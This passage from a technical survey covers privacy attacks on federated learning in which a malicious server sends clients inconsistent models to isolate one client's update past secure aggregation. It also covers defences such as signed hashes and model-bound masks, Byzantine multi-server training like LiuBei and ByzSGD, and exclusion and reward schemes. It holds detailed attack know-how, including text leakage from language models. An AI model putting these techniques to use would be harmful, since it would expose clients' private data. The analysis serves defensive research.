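The server sends the target a model it has trained as a detector. Two of its parameters get a non-zero gradient if the target's training batch contains whatever the server is looking for, and a zero gradient if it doesn't. In the other clients' models, the same two parameters always have a zero gradient. The sum at those two positions therefore comes from the target alone, and the server only has to check whether it is zero. At all other positions, the server adds up everyone's updates as usual.

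If the server sent the detector to every client, it could learn that somebody's batch had triggered the detector, but secure aggregation would hide whose. Sending different models to different clients removes that protection.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on membership inference, which means determining whether a particular picture was in the target's batch. They used ResNet20, a small image classifier, and three sets of photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The server needs its own pictures to train the detector, and they always took these from a different set than the clients' data, which gave six combinations. For each combination, they chose 50 pictures to look for and tested every batch of the private data with and without each picture.

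The detector was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 pictures, and more than 96% of the time in the worst configuration. All its mistakes were false alarms, which became more common with larger batches because these are more likely to contain a picture similar to the target.

Since half the tests included the picture, 99% accuracy means a false alarm in about 2% of the batches without it, and 96% means about 8%. If the picture is in only one batch out of a hundred, even the better detector raises about two false alarms for every correct one. Even a false alarm suggests that the client has similar pictures. A negative result reliably shows that the picture wasn't in the batch, but the client may still have it. A client that holds the picture among 1,000 others and trains on a random 128 leaves it out about 87% of the time.

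With FedAvg, local training could gradually overwrite the detector. The server can slow this because it sets the clients' learning rate. With a common learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64, accuracy stayed around 97% even after the largest number of local steps tested.

Pasquini and colleagues also say that a server could look for other properties, such as red cars, use several detectors at once, or probe several clients in the same round. They didn't test these versions.

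The paper argues that the attack has a negligible effect on the shared model, but doesn't measure the final model's accuracy. Fixing two parameters in the other clients' models is like a standard training technique that switches off a random part of the network. The target's model differs from the real one in more parameters, because the server has to train the layers that lead to the detector, but it can keep training them for the original task at the same time. The argument is convincing, at least for large groups, where one altered model among 500 contributes only 1/500 of the average for a single round. Everyone then receives the same new model, so the copies match again. A server can therefore send inconsistent models without causing visible divergence between the copies or in the training.

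### Clients that withdraw when their gradient is zero

The easiest of the several defences that Pasquini and colleagues discuss is for a client to withdraw before aggregation if its gradient is zero everywhere, which hardly ever happens in honest training. Under gradient suppression, every honest client except the target would then withdraw, and the protocol can't finish without $t$ survivors. Even if $m$ of the $n$ clients are dishonest and stay, they and the target are too few, because the usual condition $2t>n+m$ implies $t>m+1$ when at least two clients are honest.

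The check protects the target only if enough other clients run it, because the target receives the real model and sees nothing unusual. With 100 clients and a threshold of 51, the server can still isolate the target's update if 50 other clients run software too old to include the check.

The server can also use a weaker version of the attack that avoids exact zeros, so the test for zeros doesn't stop it. Pasquini and colleagues suggest sending the target an untrained model, which produces a large gradient, and the other clients a well-trained one, which produces small gradients. This version depends on the number of clients, because the sum of the small gradients tends to grow with each one added. If 99 other clients each return a gradient a hundredth the size of the target's, their sum is about a tenth the size of the target's when they point in random directions, and about the same size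 when they all point the same way.

The test does not work against the canary gradient. Many parameters have a zero gradient in ordinary training, and the number grows as training goes on, so two extra zeros are not suspicious.

### Comparing what the server sent

Both attacks fail if the clients can check that they all received the same model. They can do this by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any parameter changes. The hashes usually pass through the server, which could replace them with the ones each recipient expects, so every client has to sign its hash. To verify these signatures, the clients need to know each other's real public keys, as they do for secure aggregation itself.

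In Pasquini and colleagues' version, a client aborts unless all the hashes match. Under a weaker rule, a client could safely continue once it sees $t$ signatures on its own hash, provided that $2t>n+m$. At most one model can then get $t$ signatures, by the same counting argument as for the list of survivors.

With 64-byte signatures, each of 500 clients would download only about 32 kilobytes. The main drawback is an extra exchange of messages while phones are dropping out. Clients can combine this with the key exchange, but some protocols reuse old keys to save time, so not every round has one. Clients could also compare the model they received with a public record instead of with each other's models.

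The hash has to cover everything that affects the update. A server that could tell some clients to use a learning rate of zero would suppress their FedAvg updates without changing the model. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes an attack on LoRA, in which clients download a large pretrained model once, leave it unchanged and train only small matrices added to it. The malicious server alters both the pretrained model and the matrices so that the gradients contain the client's text. To get past secure aggregation, it sends the other clients different models that make their gradients zero. If the clients compared only the small matrices in each round, they would not notice that their pretrained models differed.

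LoRA updates can still leak a client's text, even though they contain far fewer numbers than full-model updates. Sami and colleagues recovered texts of 16 tokens (words or parts of words) almost perfectly from three of the four language models in their main test. The fourth, BERT-large, scored between 0.73 and 0.82 on a scale where 1 is an exact match. With 64 texts in a batch, they still recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens. The attack is not designed to keep the model useful. They argue that clients are unlikely to notice, because the attack needs only one early round, when accuracy is low anyway, and phones train at night with nobody watching the loss. That may be true of phones, but a hospital that monitored its training would have a better chance of noticing.

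Comparing the models sent to different clients would also catch *LOKI* (2023), an attack in which the server gives each client its own version of part of the network so that each client's data ends up in a separate place in the summed update. LOKI recovered 76% to 86% of the data from sums over 100 clients, while the best earlier attack recovered less than 1%.

Newer protocols include a check that copies of the model match. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), the server sends a short authentication code for the model through several intermediate servers, and a client stops if it receives codes that differ. Clients don't need to hear from each other, but they must trust that at least one intermediate server isn't colluding with the main one. In *NOMAI* (2026), which cites model inconsistency as the reason for its check, committees hold the model only as secret shares, so their members can't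 simply hash it. Instead, they subtract the committees' copies from each other, multiply the differences by random numbers and add up the results. The total is zero if the copies are the same and almost certainly not zero if they differ.

### Masks that depend on the model

Clients can also enforce consistency without comparing the models they receive. Pasquini and colleagues propose deriving each pair's mask from both the shared secret and the model received. Client $u$ replaces $G(s_{u,v})$ with $F(s_{u,v},w_u)$, where $w_u$ is the model $u$ received and $F$ is a function whose output looks random to anyone without the secret. The masks of $u$ and $v$ cancel only if $w_u=w_v$.

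Suppose two clients have updates 7 and 12, and arithmetic wraps around at 100. If both receive the same model, they derive the same mask, say 58. The first client uploads $7+58=65$, and the second uploads $12-58$, which wraps around to 54. The total is 119, which wraps around to the correct sum, 19. If the second client receives a different model, it derives a different mask, say 23, and uploads $12-23$, which wraps around to 89. The total then wraps around to 54, and the server can learn nothing about either update from it.

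This stops gradient suppression and the canary gradient, needs no extra messages, and also works in the protocols that tolerate dropouts. However, the clients can't tell that anyone tried to cheat, because only the server sees the meaningless total. With signed hashes, they would at least notice that the hashes don't match.

Neither comparing models nor tying the masks to them is compatible with systems that deliberately combine updates from different models. In asynchronous training, for example, slow clients return updates to an older version of the model. Pasquini and colleagues considered it an open problem to prevent the attack efficiently in such systems.

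### Noise, encryption and secure hardware

Differential privacy helps only if the clients add the noise themselves, because a malicious server can leave out noise it is supposed to add. When clients add their own noise, gradient suppression is less harmful than real exclusion in that it doesn't remove the affected clients' noise. Those clients still add noise to their zeros, so the total noise stays the same, and $\varepsilon$ doesn't change because the formal guarantee doesn't depend on the other clients' updates.

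With a larger $\varepsilon$, the differential privacy guarantee is weak, and clients in practice rely on other clients' updates to hide their own. They lose that protection when the server isolates the target's update. Pasquini and colleagues add that any information that gets through the noise must then come from the target, so the server knows which client it is about.

Encrypting the model may not help either. In some systems the server computes on parameters it can't read, but it can still alter them so that the gradients vanish. It needs at least one colluding client to see the decrypted result. Secure hardware that ran only the approved program would stop both attacks if it worked perfectly. Pasquini and colleagues doubt that it does, because attackers can learn secrets from side effects such as timing, and protecting against this slows the computation.

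### One harmful model for everyone

Comparing models or tying masks to them doesn't stop a server that sends every client the same harmful model. The test for zeros doesn't either, if the model leaves most of the gradient intact. By putting a detector in everyone's model, the server can learn that someone has the picture. If it can also rig the selection so that it controls all the other participants, it knows which client has the picture, and all the hashes still match. The clients therefore need fair selection as well as consistent models.

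A server may also be able to extract whole records from an honestly computed sum. In *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), the server adjusts the model's parameters from round to round to separate the records in a client's batch. The server needs only rough limits on the values, not a sample of similar data. According to *No More Guessing*, this attack recovers up to 1,024 photographs from a batch in ten rounds. With the later attack in *No More Guessing*, the server can also certify that it has isolated a record and recovered it exactly. This matters for tables of numbers, where a wrong reconstruction can look as plausible as a right one.

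The attacks in both papers target a single client's gradient. If ten hospitals each compute one gradient on 100 records, the sum is equivalent to the gradient on a batch of 1,000. In principle, the attack could work on that sum, provided the same hospitals used the same records in every round. The server would get the records but wouldn't know which hospital each record came from unless the records revealed it.

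Wang and Li's test of the received model offers some reassurance, but their analysis concerned attacks that extract training data. A server has much less to hide when it uses a detector that answers one yes-or-no question, so the test may be less likely to catch it.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* proposes a protocol that reveals the sum at a position in the update only if at least $t$ honest clients contributed a non-zero value there, without checking the model. Many attacks work because only one client has a non-zero value at some position, whether or not the models differ. Each client tells the server which of its values are non-zero and adds extra masks to them. A group of helpers removes these masks only where enough clients contributed. If the server exaggerates the count, the helpers' masks don't match those in the sum, and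 the value stays hidden. To allow for colluding clients, the helpers raise the threshold by the largest number of colluders expected. With up to 20 colluders and $t=10$, they would wait for 30 contributors.

To save time, the protocol covers only the layers that reconstruction attacks usually target, which make up 5% to 40% of the update. Gradient suppression would still expose the rest of the target's update. The protocol also counts a tiny value as a contribution, so it wouldn't stop the version of the attack that makes the other clients' gradients small instead of zero.

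It does not protect against the canary gradient, and the paper leaves such attacks out of scope. The attack works as before if the two parameters are in an unprotected layer. It becomes easier if they are in a protected layer, because the server can tell from each client's list of non-zero positions whether the detector found anything. The server could then send the same detector to everyone and still learn which clients had the picture.

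## Several servers, some of them Byzantine

Clients that compare hashes can find out that a server sent them different models, but then they can only stop training. Other research tries to keep training correctly despite a malicious server. It replaces the single server with several, each with its own copy of the model, and assumes that most of them are honest. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital or bank that trains a model across its branches and can't fully trust any of the machines.

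### Why robust averaging is not enough

Earlier research on Byzantine training mostly assumed that some clients send false updates and the server is honest. Its main tool is a robust aggregation rule, which replaces the average with a result that a few false updates can't move far. In minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), for example, a server that expects at most $f$ false updates among $n$ averages the $n-f$ updates that lie closest together. If the gradients are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and $-50$, the plain average is $-11.75$, while MDA with $f=1$ gives 1.0.

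But the server runs the rule, so a malicious server can skip it and send out any model. It can also use the rule as an excuse to exclude clients, because an honest server would discard some updates too.

With several servers, every client sends its gradient to all of them. Each server applies the robust rule and updates its own copy of the model. The clients then receive a model from each server, and the honest servers can outvote one that sends a false model.

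State machine replication, the standard way to run several copies of a server, keeps the copies identical by making them agree on every message and its order. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider this impractical for models of hundreds of megabytes. They point out that training doesn't need full agreement, because the honest copies can differ a little as long as they all converge to a good model.

### Four servers, one of them false

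Suppose a model has one parameter, and a client receives the values 0.98, 1.00 and 1.03 from three honest servers and 101 from a false one. The mean is about 26. The median, which for four values is the average of the middle two, is 1.015. If the false server sends $-99$ instead, the median is 0.99. Whatever the false server sends, the median stays between 0.99 and 1.015.

This also limits the harm from inconsistent models. The false server can send 101 to one client and $-99$ to another, but the two clients' medians differ by only 0.025. If the three honest copies are equal, the false server has no effect.

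A mean can make the whole training blow up. Let every client have the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at 5. Three servers hold the current model $\theta$, and the fourth sends $-10\theta$. Clients that take the mean compute their gradients at

$$\frac{3\theta-10\theta}{4}=-1.75\,\theta ,$$

so the honest servers update their copies to $1.175\,\theta+0.1$. After 50 rounds, these copies have reached about 17,700. With a median, the clients compute their gradients at $\theta$, and after 50 rounds the honest copies are within 0.03 of 1, exactly as if nobody had lied.

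For a model with several parameters, a client takes the median of each parameter separately. Each median stays within the range of the honest values as long as most of the models the client uses are honest, so with up to $f$ Byzantine servers it needs at least $2f+1$ models. If messages can take arbitrarily long, the client can't wait for all $n$ servers, because $f$ of them might never answer. It can count on only $n-f$ answers, so $n$ must be at least $3f+1$.

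### How honest servers drift apart

GuanYu (2019) implements this idea. According to the survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), it was in theory the first algorithm to tolerate both Byzantine servers and Byzantine clients, which this literature calls workers. Each round has three exchanges of messages instead of the usual two. First, the servers send their models to the clients, and each client takes the median and computes a gradient at that point. The clients then send their gradients to the servers, which apply a robust rule and update their copies of the model. Finally, the servers exchange their updated copies and take the median again.

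The last exchange is necessary because the models on honest servers can drift apart. GuanYu allows messages to take any amount of time, so each server uses the gradients that arrive first, which may come from different clients than those another server uses. In the four-client example, a server that receives gradients only from the first three clients computes a mean gradient of $\theta$, and one that receives them only from the last three computes $\theta-4/3$. With a learning rate of 0.1, two copies of the model that started equal are 0.13 apart after one step. False clients can widen the gap by sending different gradients to different servers. Without a correction, the gap can keep growing, as it did when a server sent different gradients to two pairs of clients.

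GuanYu's analysis assumed that the honest copies never move more than a fixed distance apart. The survey and GuanYu's successors both call this a weakness, because the assumption can fail. ByzSGD, the algorithm in the 2020 version of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' paper, replaces the assumption with a proof that taking the median brings the copies closer together.

The proof requires each server to use at least $2f+2$ models, one more than an honest majority requires, so there must be at least $3f+2$ servers in total. Suppose one of five servers is Byzantine and the honest servers' models are at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Each honest server takes the median of four models, at least three of them honest. By sending very low values to some servers and very high values to others, the Byzantine server can push the lowest median down to 0.95 and the highest up to 1.15. The gap between the honest models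 still shrinks from 0.3 to at most 0.2. If each server used only three models, the Byzantine server could keep one honest model at 0.9 and another at 1.2, leaving the gap at 0.3.

Even with four models per server, the gap doesn't shrink every time. Suppose the honest copies are at 0.9, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.2. If each server receives models mostly from servers with the same value as its own, the Byzantine server can keep both groups at their current values. If every server receives both low copies and only one high copy, the gap shrinks to 0.15 or less. The proof therefore assumes that every combination of arrivals has some chance of occurring, and it shows that the gap shrinks on average. An attacker that also controlled the network could violate this assumption by delaying certain messages.

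Let $\Delta_t$ be the largest difference between honest copies in each parameter, summed over all parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{t+1}]\le(m+A\eta_t)\,\Delta_t+B\eta_t ,$$

where $m$ is less than 1 and measures the pull of the median, and $A$ and $B$ measure how much a training step can push the copies apart. With a small constant learning rate $\eta$, the expected gap eventually falls to about $B\eta/(1-m-A\eta)$ or less. If $m=0.9$ and $A=B=1$, that is 0.11 for $\eta=0.01$ and 0.01 for $\eta=0.001$. When the learning rate shrinks to zero during training, so does the gap.

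The accompanying convergence theorem states that the gradient of the loss goes to zero at every honest server, but it also assumes that this gradient always stays above a positive constant. These can't both be true. A safer, weaker reading is that the honest copies move towards a minimum until they get fairly close, which agrees with the paper's remark that MDA converges only to a region around the minimum.

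### LiuBei: download one model and check it

GuanYu needs five servers to tolerate one Byzantine server. With 20 clients, a round then takes 100 downloads, 100 uploads and 20 transfers between servers, compared with 40 transfers in ordinary training with one server. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) reduces this number with an algorithm called LiuBei, in which each client downloads only one model per round and tests whether it is plausible. LiuBei needs at least $3f+1$ servers to tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones. With four servers, one of them Byzantine, the same round takes 20 downloads and 80 uploads if the clients accept the first model they get.

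LiuBei assumes a synchronous network, in which every honest machine answers within some time limit. All machines start with the same model. In each round, every server collects the clients' gradients, combines them with MDA and updates its copy. Meanwhile, each client predicts the result by taking a step with its own gradient $g$:

$$\hat\theta=\theta-\eta g .$$

It then downloads a model $\theta'$ from one server, computes its gradient $g'$ at $\theta'$ and applies two tests. If the model fails either test, the client asks the next server. Clients also ask a different server each round, so a Byzantine server can't serve the same client every time.

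The Lipschitz filter takes its name from the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gradient can change as the parameters change. The client estimates this rate as

$$k=\frac{\lVert g'-g\rVert}{\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert}$$

and accepts the model if $k$ is no larger than the $(n-f)/n$ quantile of its earlier values. For four servers this is the 75th percentile, the level that only a quarter of those values exceed. In the example with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, a client at 5 has a gradient of 4 and predicts 4.6. An honest server also sends 4.6, which gives $k=1$. A false server that sends 105 gives $k=250$, and the client rejects the model. But a server that sends 5.4 also gives $k=1$, although it moved the model in the wrong direction, because the filter measures only the size of the change.

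The models filter limits the distance between the downloaded model and the predicted one:

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta'\rVert<\eta\,\lVert g\rVert\left(\frac{(3T+2)(n_w-f_w)}{4f_w}+2\big((t-1)\bmod T\big)\right).$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of clients, $f_w$ is the number that might be false, and $T$ is the number of rounds between model exchanges among the servers. The learning rate and gradient on the right-hand side apparently come from the last exchange. The paper's index for them, $T\cdot(t\bmod T)$, usually refers to a future round and is probably a misprint.

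This limit is very loose. In the experiments, $T$ was 333 and up to 8 of the 20 clients could be false, so the client would accept a model 375 gradient steps away from its prediction just after an exchange, and more than 1,000 steps away just before the next. The steps have to be small for such a large $T$, so on a simple quadratic loss, 375 of them cover only a little over a third of the distance to the minimum. But the model at 5.4 in the example would also pass this test. With seven clients, of which three might be false, and $T=3$, the limit is about 1.5, and 5.4 is only 0.8 from the predicted 4.6.

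Accepting the false model does little harm. The client computes a gradient of 4.4 instead of 3.6, which still points towards the minimum, and the honest servers never copy the false model. As training approaches the minimum, the gradients shrink, and so does the distance the filter allows.

Every $T$ rounds, the servers send each other their models and combine them using the "mean around the median", which for each parameter averages the $n-f$ values closest to the median. With the earlier values of 0.98, 1.00, 1.03 and 101, it drops the 101 and gives 1.003. The clients then download the new models from all the servers and combine them in the same way. The honest servers' copies drift apart between exchanges, so a larger $T$ saves time but makes it easier for a Byzantine server to pass as honest.

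### What the experiments measured

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested LiuBei mainly on CIFAR-10 photographs with a network of 1.8 million parameters. They compared it with GuanYu and with ordinary training in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. Compared with ordinary training, LiuBei lost around 5% in accuracy and took around 24% longer to converge. It processed up to 70% more updates per second than GuanYu, with the largest gains on large models. These comparisons included no attacks, so they show how much the protection slows training and reduces accuracy, but not how well it works.

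El-Mhamdi and colleagues merged the GuanYu and LiuBei papers into the ByzSGD paper in 2020. ByzSGD has a version for asynchronous networks and a faster one, based on LiuBei's filters, for synchronous networks. ByzSGD's slowest configuration took around 32% longer than ordinary training to reach 60% accuracy. *Genuinely distributed Byzantine machine learning* (2022), the journal version, adds a PyTorch implementation and reports the same overhead.

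In the attack experiments, one of LiuBei's four servers was false. It multiplied the correct model by a negative number, set a random 10% of the parameters to zero, replaced the parameters with random numbers, or multiplied every parameter by 1.035. LiuBei reached the same accuracy under all four attacks as without any. Some false models passed one filter, but none passed both. The filters also rejected less than 1% of honest models over 500 rounds. That is surprisingly few, because if $k$ fluctuates around a steady level, it should exceed the 75th percentile for a quarter of honest models. Perhaps $k$ fell during training, or the software accepted models that the published rule would reject.

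None of these tests had the Byzantine server deliberately send different models to different clients. It applied the same kind of distortion for every client, although the random attacks would have produced different models if the server drew new random numbers for each one. The proof for ByzSGD covers inconsistent models, since it allows a Byzantine server to send anything to anyone. For LiuBei, a server that tailors its models to each client is a harder test than any of the four, because it could send each client a model that only just passes that client's filters.

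The papers also give no accuracy for ordinary training with a false server. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that plain TensorFlow doesn't converge in Byzantine environments, citing earlier work, and use it only for comparisons without attacks. For some of the attacks the result is easy to predict. If the only server sends out random parameters, the model can only guess, so it gets about 10% of CIFAR-10 right. Multiplying by 1.035 looks harmless, but a lone server can do it after every update. In the one-parameter example this gives

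$$\theta_{t+1}=1.035\,(0.9\,\theta_t+0.1),$$

and the model settles at 1.51 instead of 1. A distortion of 3.5% per round shifts the limit by 51%, because each training step corrects only a tenth of the error. If one of four servers does this and the clients take the median, the model settles at 1.

The closest measurement of an undefended system is the experiment by Wu and colleagues on excluding clients that hold pictures of trucks. That attack withheld updates but sent no false models, so the experiment shows the benefit of several servers only against exclusion.

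Byzantine clients did more damage than the Byzantine server in these tests. When 8 of the 20 clients sent gradients designed to fool robust aggregation rules, LiuBei's accuracy fell from 67% to around 40%. The honest gradients varied more than MDA allows, even though all the clients had similar data.

### Clients with unusual data look like attackers

LiuBei and ByzSGD both assume that the clients' data are independent and identically distributed. Each honest gradient is then the true gradient plus noise, so a gradient far from the others is probably false. The operator of a data centre can shuffle the data to meet this assumption. In federated learning the data stay with the clients, and the assumption can fail because, for example, a children's hospital has different patients from a general one.

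In the four-client example, the first three clients have the gradient $\theta$ at any $\theta$, and the fourth has $\theta-4$. If the servers allow for one false client, MDA averages the three equal gradients and discards the other. The model converges to 0, as it would if a malicious server had excluded the fourth client, even though every server is honest and every client sent its true gradient.

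The fourth client would also reject the honest servers. Starting from 5, their model moves to 4.5, then 4.05, then 3.645. The fourth client's own gradients at 5, 4.5 and 4.05 are 1, 0.5 and 0.05, so it predicts much smaller steps. Its values of $k$ are 5, 9 and 81, each larger than those before it, so the Lipschitz filter rejects every honest model from the second round on. A false server that knew the client's data could send the model the client predicted, 4.45 in the second round, and the client would accept it because it passes both filters.

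If the servers trust all clients and set $f_w=0$, MDA becomes the ordinary average over all clients. But the models filter no longer excludes anything, because its limit has $f_w$ in its denominator. The Lipschitz filter still compares the downloaded model with the client's own gradient.

Real clients usually differ less than these four, so the harm would be smaller. For the setting without central servers, El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave data that are not identically distributed as an open question. I think such data are the biggest obstacle to using either algorithm in federated learning, because exclusion matters most for clients whose data differ from everyone else's.

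LiuBei's filters are also a problem for phones, since a phone that takes part only once has no earlier values of $k$ to compare with. The analysis doesn't fit FedAvg well either, because it assumes that every client returns one gradient per round, while FedAvg clients take many steps and move further from the common model.

*Fed MS Fault Tolerant Federated Edge Learning with Multiple Byzantine Servers*, by Qi, Ma and colleagues, presents Fed-MS, which is designed for federated learning from the start. It is meant for networks whose servers are near the clients, often outdoors, where attackers can reach them more easily than in a data centre. Fed-MS combines several servers with a model filter based on the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. For example, if the values are 0.98, 1.00, 1.03 and 101, dropping the highest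 and lowest leaves two values with an average of 1.015.

A client that takes a trimmed mean compares the servers' models only with each other, so having unusual data doesn't make it reject the honest ones. This works only if the honest servers have similar models. Suppose each of the four clients had its own server, and the servers' models had settled at 0, 0, 0 and 4. The trimmed mean would be 0, and the fourth client would again have no effect on the result. To prevent this, every server must receive updates from every kind of client, which takes either many uploads or a careful assignment of clients to servers.

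### One operator with four servers

All these guarantees depend on the number of Byzantine servers staying below a limit. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over each server, independently of the others. With a single server, the attacker controls training 5% of the time. With four servers, the attacker needs at least two, which happens only 1.4% of the time. With seven, the attacker needs at least three, and the chance falls to 0.4%.

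Servers that belong to one operator don't fail independently. They probably run the same software in the same data centre, and the same few employees can log in to all of them. If there is a 1% chance that someone steals an administrator's password and takes control of every server, adding servers can't bring the risk below 1%. If the operator is malicious, all of its servers must be treated as malicious too.

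Replication within one organisation therefore protects against broken hardware, an intruder who gets into one machine and perhaps a single dishonest employee. Such replication suits the example of a hospital or bank with many branches, whose management wants the training to succeed. It does not protect rival banks that hire an outside company to run the servers.

Organisations that don't trust each other could run one server each. Ten hospitals with ten servers could tolerate three Byzantine servers under LiuBei's condition and two under ByzSGD's, so a malicious hospital would need several partners to corrupt the model. The hospitals would still have to deal with differences in their data, and each would have to keep a server running. Uploading to every server is a heavy burden for phones. ResNet-50, one of the networks in the speed tests, takes up 90 megabytes, so each phone would upload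 360 megabytes per round to four servers.

Adding servers makes the model harder to corrupt but weakens privacy in these systems. MDA has to compare individual gradients, so the servers can't use secure aggregation in its usual form, and every server sees every client's gradient. A single malicious server can therefore leak them all. If each of four independent servers has a 5% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is 18.5%. Protocols that split each update into secret shares avoid this conflict, because a server that holds one share can't read the update. PRoVEFL needs only one honest server among those that hold the shares.

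## When different models for different clients are part of the agreement

A server that excludes clients or sends them different models may be doing so at the clients' request. Competing airlines might train a model together to predict engine failures but refuse to let a direct rival benefit from their data. Two banks might have to keep their updates out of each other's models to comply with data sovereignty laws. *A Taxonomy and Resolution Strategy for Client-Level Disagreements in Federated Learning* (Rosendal and Oprescu, 2026) describes a server that builds several models in each round to respect such restrictions.

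### Four ways to exclude a client

In a full exclusion, a client leaves the training, so it sends no updates and receives no models. In an inbound exclusion, a client refuses another client's updates for its own model. In an outbound exclusion, a client keeps its updates out of another client's model. A bidirectional exclusion combines inbound and outbound exclusion, so neither client influences the other's model. The table shows whose updates enter each model when there are three clients.

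| Exclusion | Model of client 1 | Model of client 2 | Model of client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: client 1 leaves | no model | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Inbound: client 1 refuses client 2's updates | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Outbound: client 2 keeps its updates from client 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Bidirectional: clients 1 and 2 exclude each other | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

If client 3 had refused client 2's updates, the models would be the same as in the outbound row. The algorithm converts every outbound exclusion into an inbound one before it builds the models. So nobody can tell from the models which client asked for an exclusion, or whether any client did.

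Clients can also withhold part of their data, or let an exclusion expire after a set number of rounds. A "deep" exclusion also removes a client's past contributions, which is much harder because the other clients' later updates depend on models the excluded client helped train. In the earlier four-client example, $c=0$ for clients 1 to 3, $c=4$ for client 4, and the shared model settles at 1. If each client then takes one local step at a learning rate of 0.1, they return 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.3. Averaging the first three gives 0.9, but a model trained without client 4 would settle at 0. Rosendal and Oprescu tested a deep exclusion in which the server re-averages stored models. Re-averaging can't completely remove the client's influence unless the stored models are free of it or the other clients retrain.

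### How an excluded client's influence leaks back

The obvious way to respect an exclusion is to average, for each client, only the updates it accepts. This fails after the first round. Suppose client 1 refuses client 4's updates and the others refuse nobody's. Write $x$ for client 1's model and $y$ for the model of the other three. After one local step each, the server computes

$$x'=\frac{0.9x+0.9y+0.9y}{3},\qquad y'=\frac{0.9x+0.9y+0.9y+(0.9y+0.4)}{4}.$$

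Client 1's model settles at about 0.65 instead of 0, because clients 2 and 3 start from a model that contains client 4's updates and pass on client 4's influence. The other three clients' model is also wrong, settling at 0.76 instead of 1, because client 1 starts training from a different model.

Rosendal and Oprescu solve both problems by keeping a separate model, or "track", for each distinct set of exclusions. A client trains separately on every track that accepts its updates, each time starting from that track's current model. Client 1 uses only the model built from clients 1 to 3, but it also trains on the track for all four, so the other clients still benefit from its data. The two tracks settle at the correct values, 0 and 1.

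Honoring exclusions requires extra training. One inbound exclusion among three clients raises the number of local training runs per round from three to five, and a bidirectional exclusion raises it to seven. If each of $n$ clients excludes $k$ others and no two have the same list, the number is $n(n-k)$. For 50 clients with one exclusion each, that is 2,450 runs instead of 50. Clients with the same exclusions share a track, so fewer runs are needed when many clients exclude the same competitor.

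The tests simulated 34 scenarios with up to 50 clients on one computer, using handwritten digits from MNIST and simulated sensor data from aircraft engines. Working out the tracks took less than a millisecond per round, and local training took most of the time. The running time grew linearly with the number of clients when the extra clients had no disagreements. It grew faster than linearly when the number of clients, the number involved in disagreements and the exclusions per client all rose together. The simulation left out network delays, which would matter because every extra track requires another download and upload.

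Rosendal and Oprescu report stable learning on both tracks in the scenario with one inbound exclusion, so the tracks themselves don't seem to disrupt training. How much accuracy a client loses through an exclusion depends on the data it gives up. A client that excludes the only other client with examples of some class should expect a model that can't recognise that class.

### Tracks do not keep models secret

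The tracks control which model a client uses, but they don't stop it from seeing other models. In the outbound example, client 3's own model leaves out client 2's updates. But client 3 also has to train on the common track for clients 1 and 2, so the server sends it the model that client 2 wanted to keep from it. An airline that excludes a rival in this way has to trust the rival to delete the common model after each round. The server could let client 3 skip the common track, but then clients 1 and 2 would lose the benefit of its data.

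Rosendal and Oprescu warn that clients could misuse exclusions to attack others' privacy by comparing models. Suppose client 1 refuses client 4's updates and both tracks start from the same model. Client 1 trains on both, so after the first round it can work out the mean gradient with and without client 4, and from these calculate client 4's gradient. A malicious server can do much the same by comparing the sums of two rounds. Secure aggregation wouldn't prevent this, because the clients agreed to reveal both sums.

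### Better models for clients that contribute more

A server may also reward clients for their contributions by sending them different models. Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, give the example of a large bank that hesitates to train with smaller ones because it could lose market share by sharing what it has learned. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (2019) had already proposed giving each participant a version of the model that matches its contribution, instead of paying money. Unlike money, which has to be divided, a model can be copied for everyone, as *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) points out. The server therefore has to make some copies worse on purpose to reward clients unequally.

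In the scheme of Lyu and colleagues, the server tests each client's update on a validation set and converts the accuracy into a reputation. The reputation, together with the size or variety of the client's data, determines how many entries of the aggregated gradient the client receives, starting with the largest in magnitude. A client entitled to half of the gradient $(4,-3,1,0.5)$ receives $(4,-3,0,0)$. The server expels clients whose reputation falls below a third of an equal share, or a sixth when clients hold different numbers of classes.

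With 20 clients on MNIST, even the top contributor did worse under this scheme than it could have under FedAvg. Its model was 93.25% accurate, compared with 90.64% when it trained alone and 96.26% for the best client under FedAvg. Lyu and colleagues found that every client still did better than it did alone, but later tests with a different network don't support this. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (Xu and Lyu, 2020) reports that when ten clients held different numbers of classes, their accuracy averaged 34% under the scheme and 53% when they trained alone.

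Xu and Lyu replace the validation set with the cosine similarity between a client's gradient and the aggregate, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions. Xu, Lyu and colleagues, in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, use the same similarity as a cheap approximation of the Shapley value. If $r_i$ is a moving average of client $i$'s similarity, scaled so that all clients' values add up to 1, and the model has $D$ parameters, the client receives the

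$$q_i=\left\lfloor D\,\frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_j\tanh(\beta r_j)}\right\rfloor$$

largest entries of the aggregated gradient, with zeros in place of the rest. The setting $\beta$ controls the generosity of the scheme, and as it grows without limit everyone receives the full gradient. In one experiment, five clients had 600 MNIST images each, and three of them had random errors in their labels. These are the averages over training with $\beta=1$:

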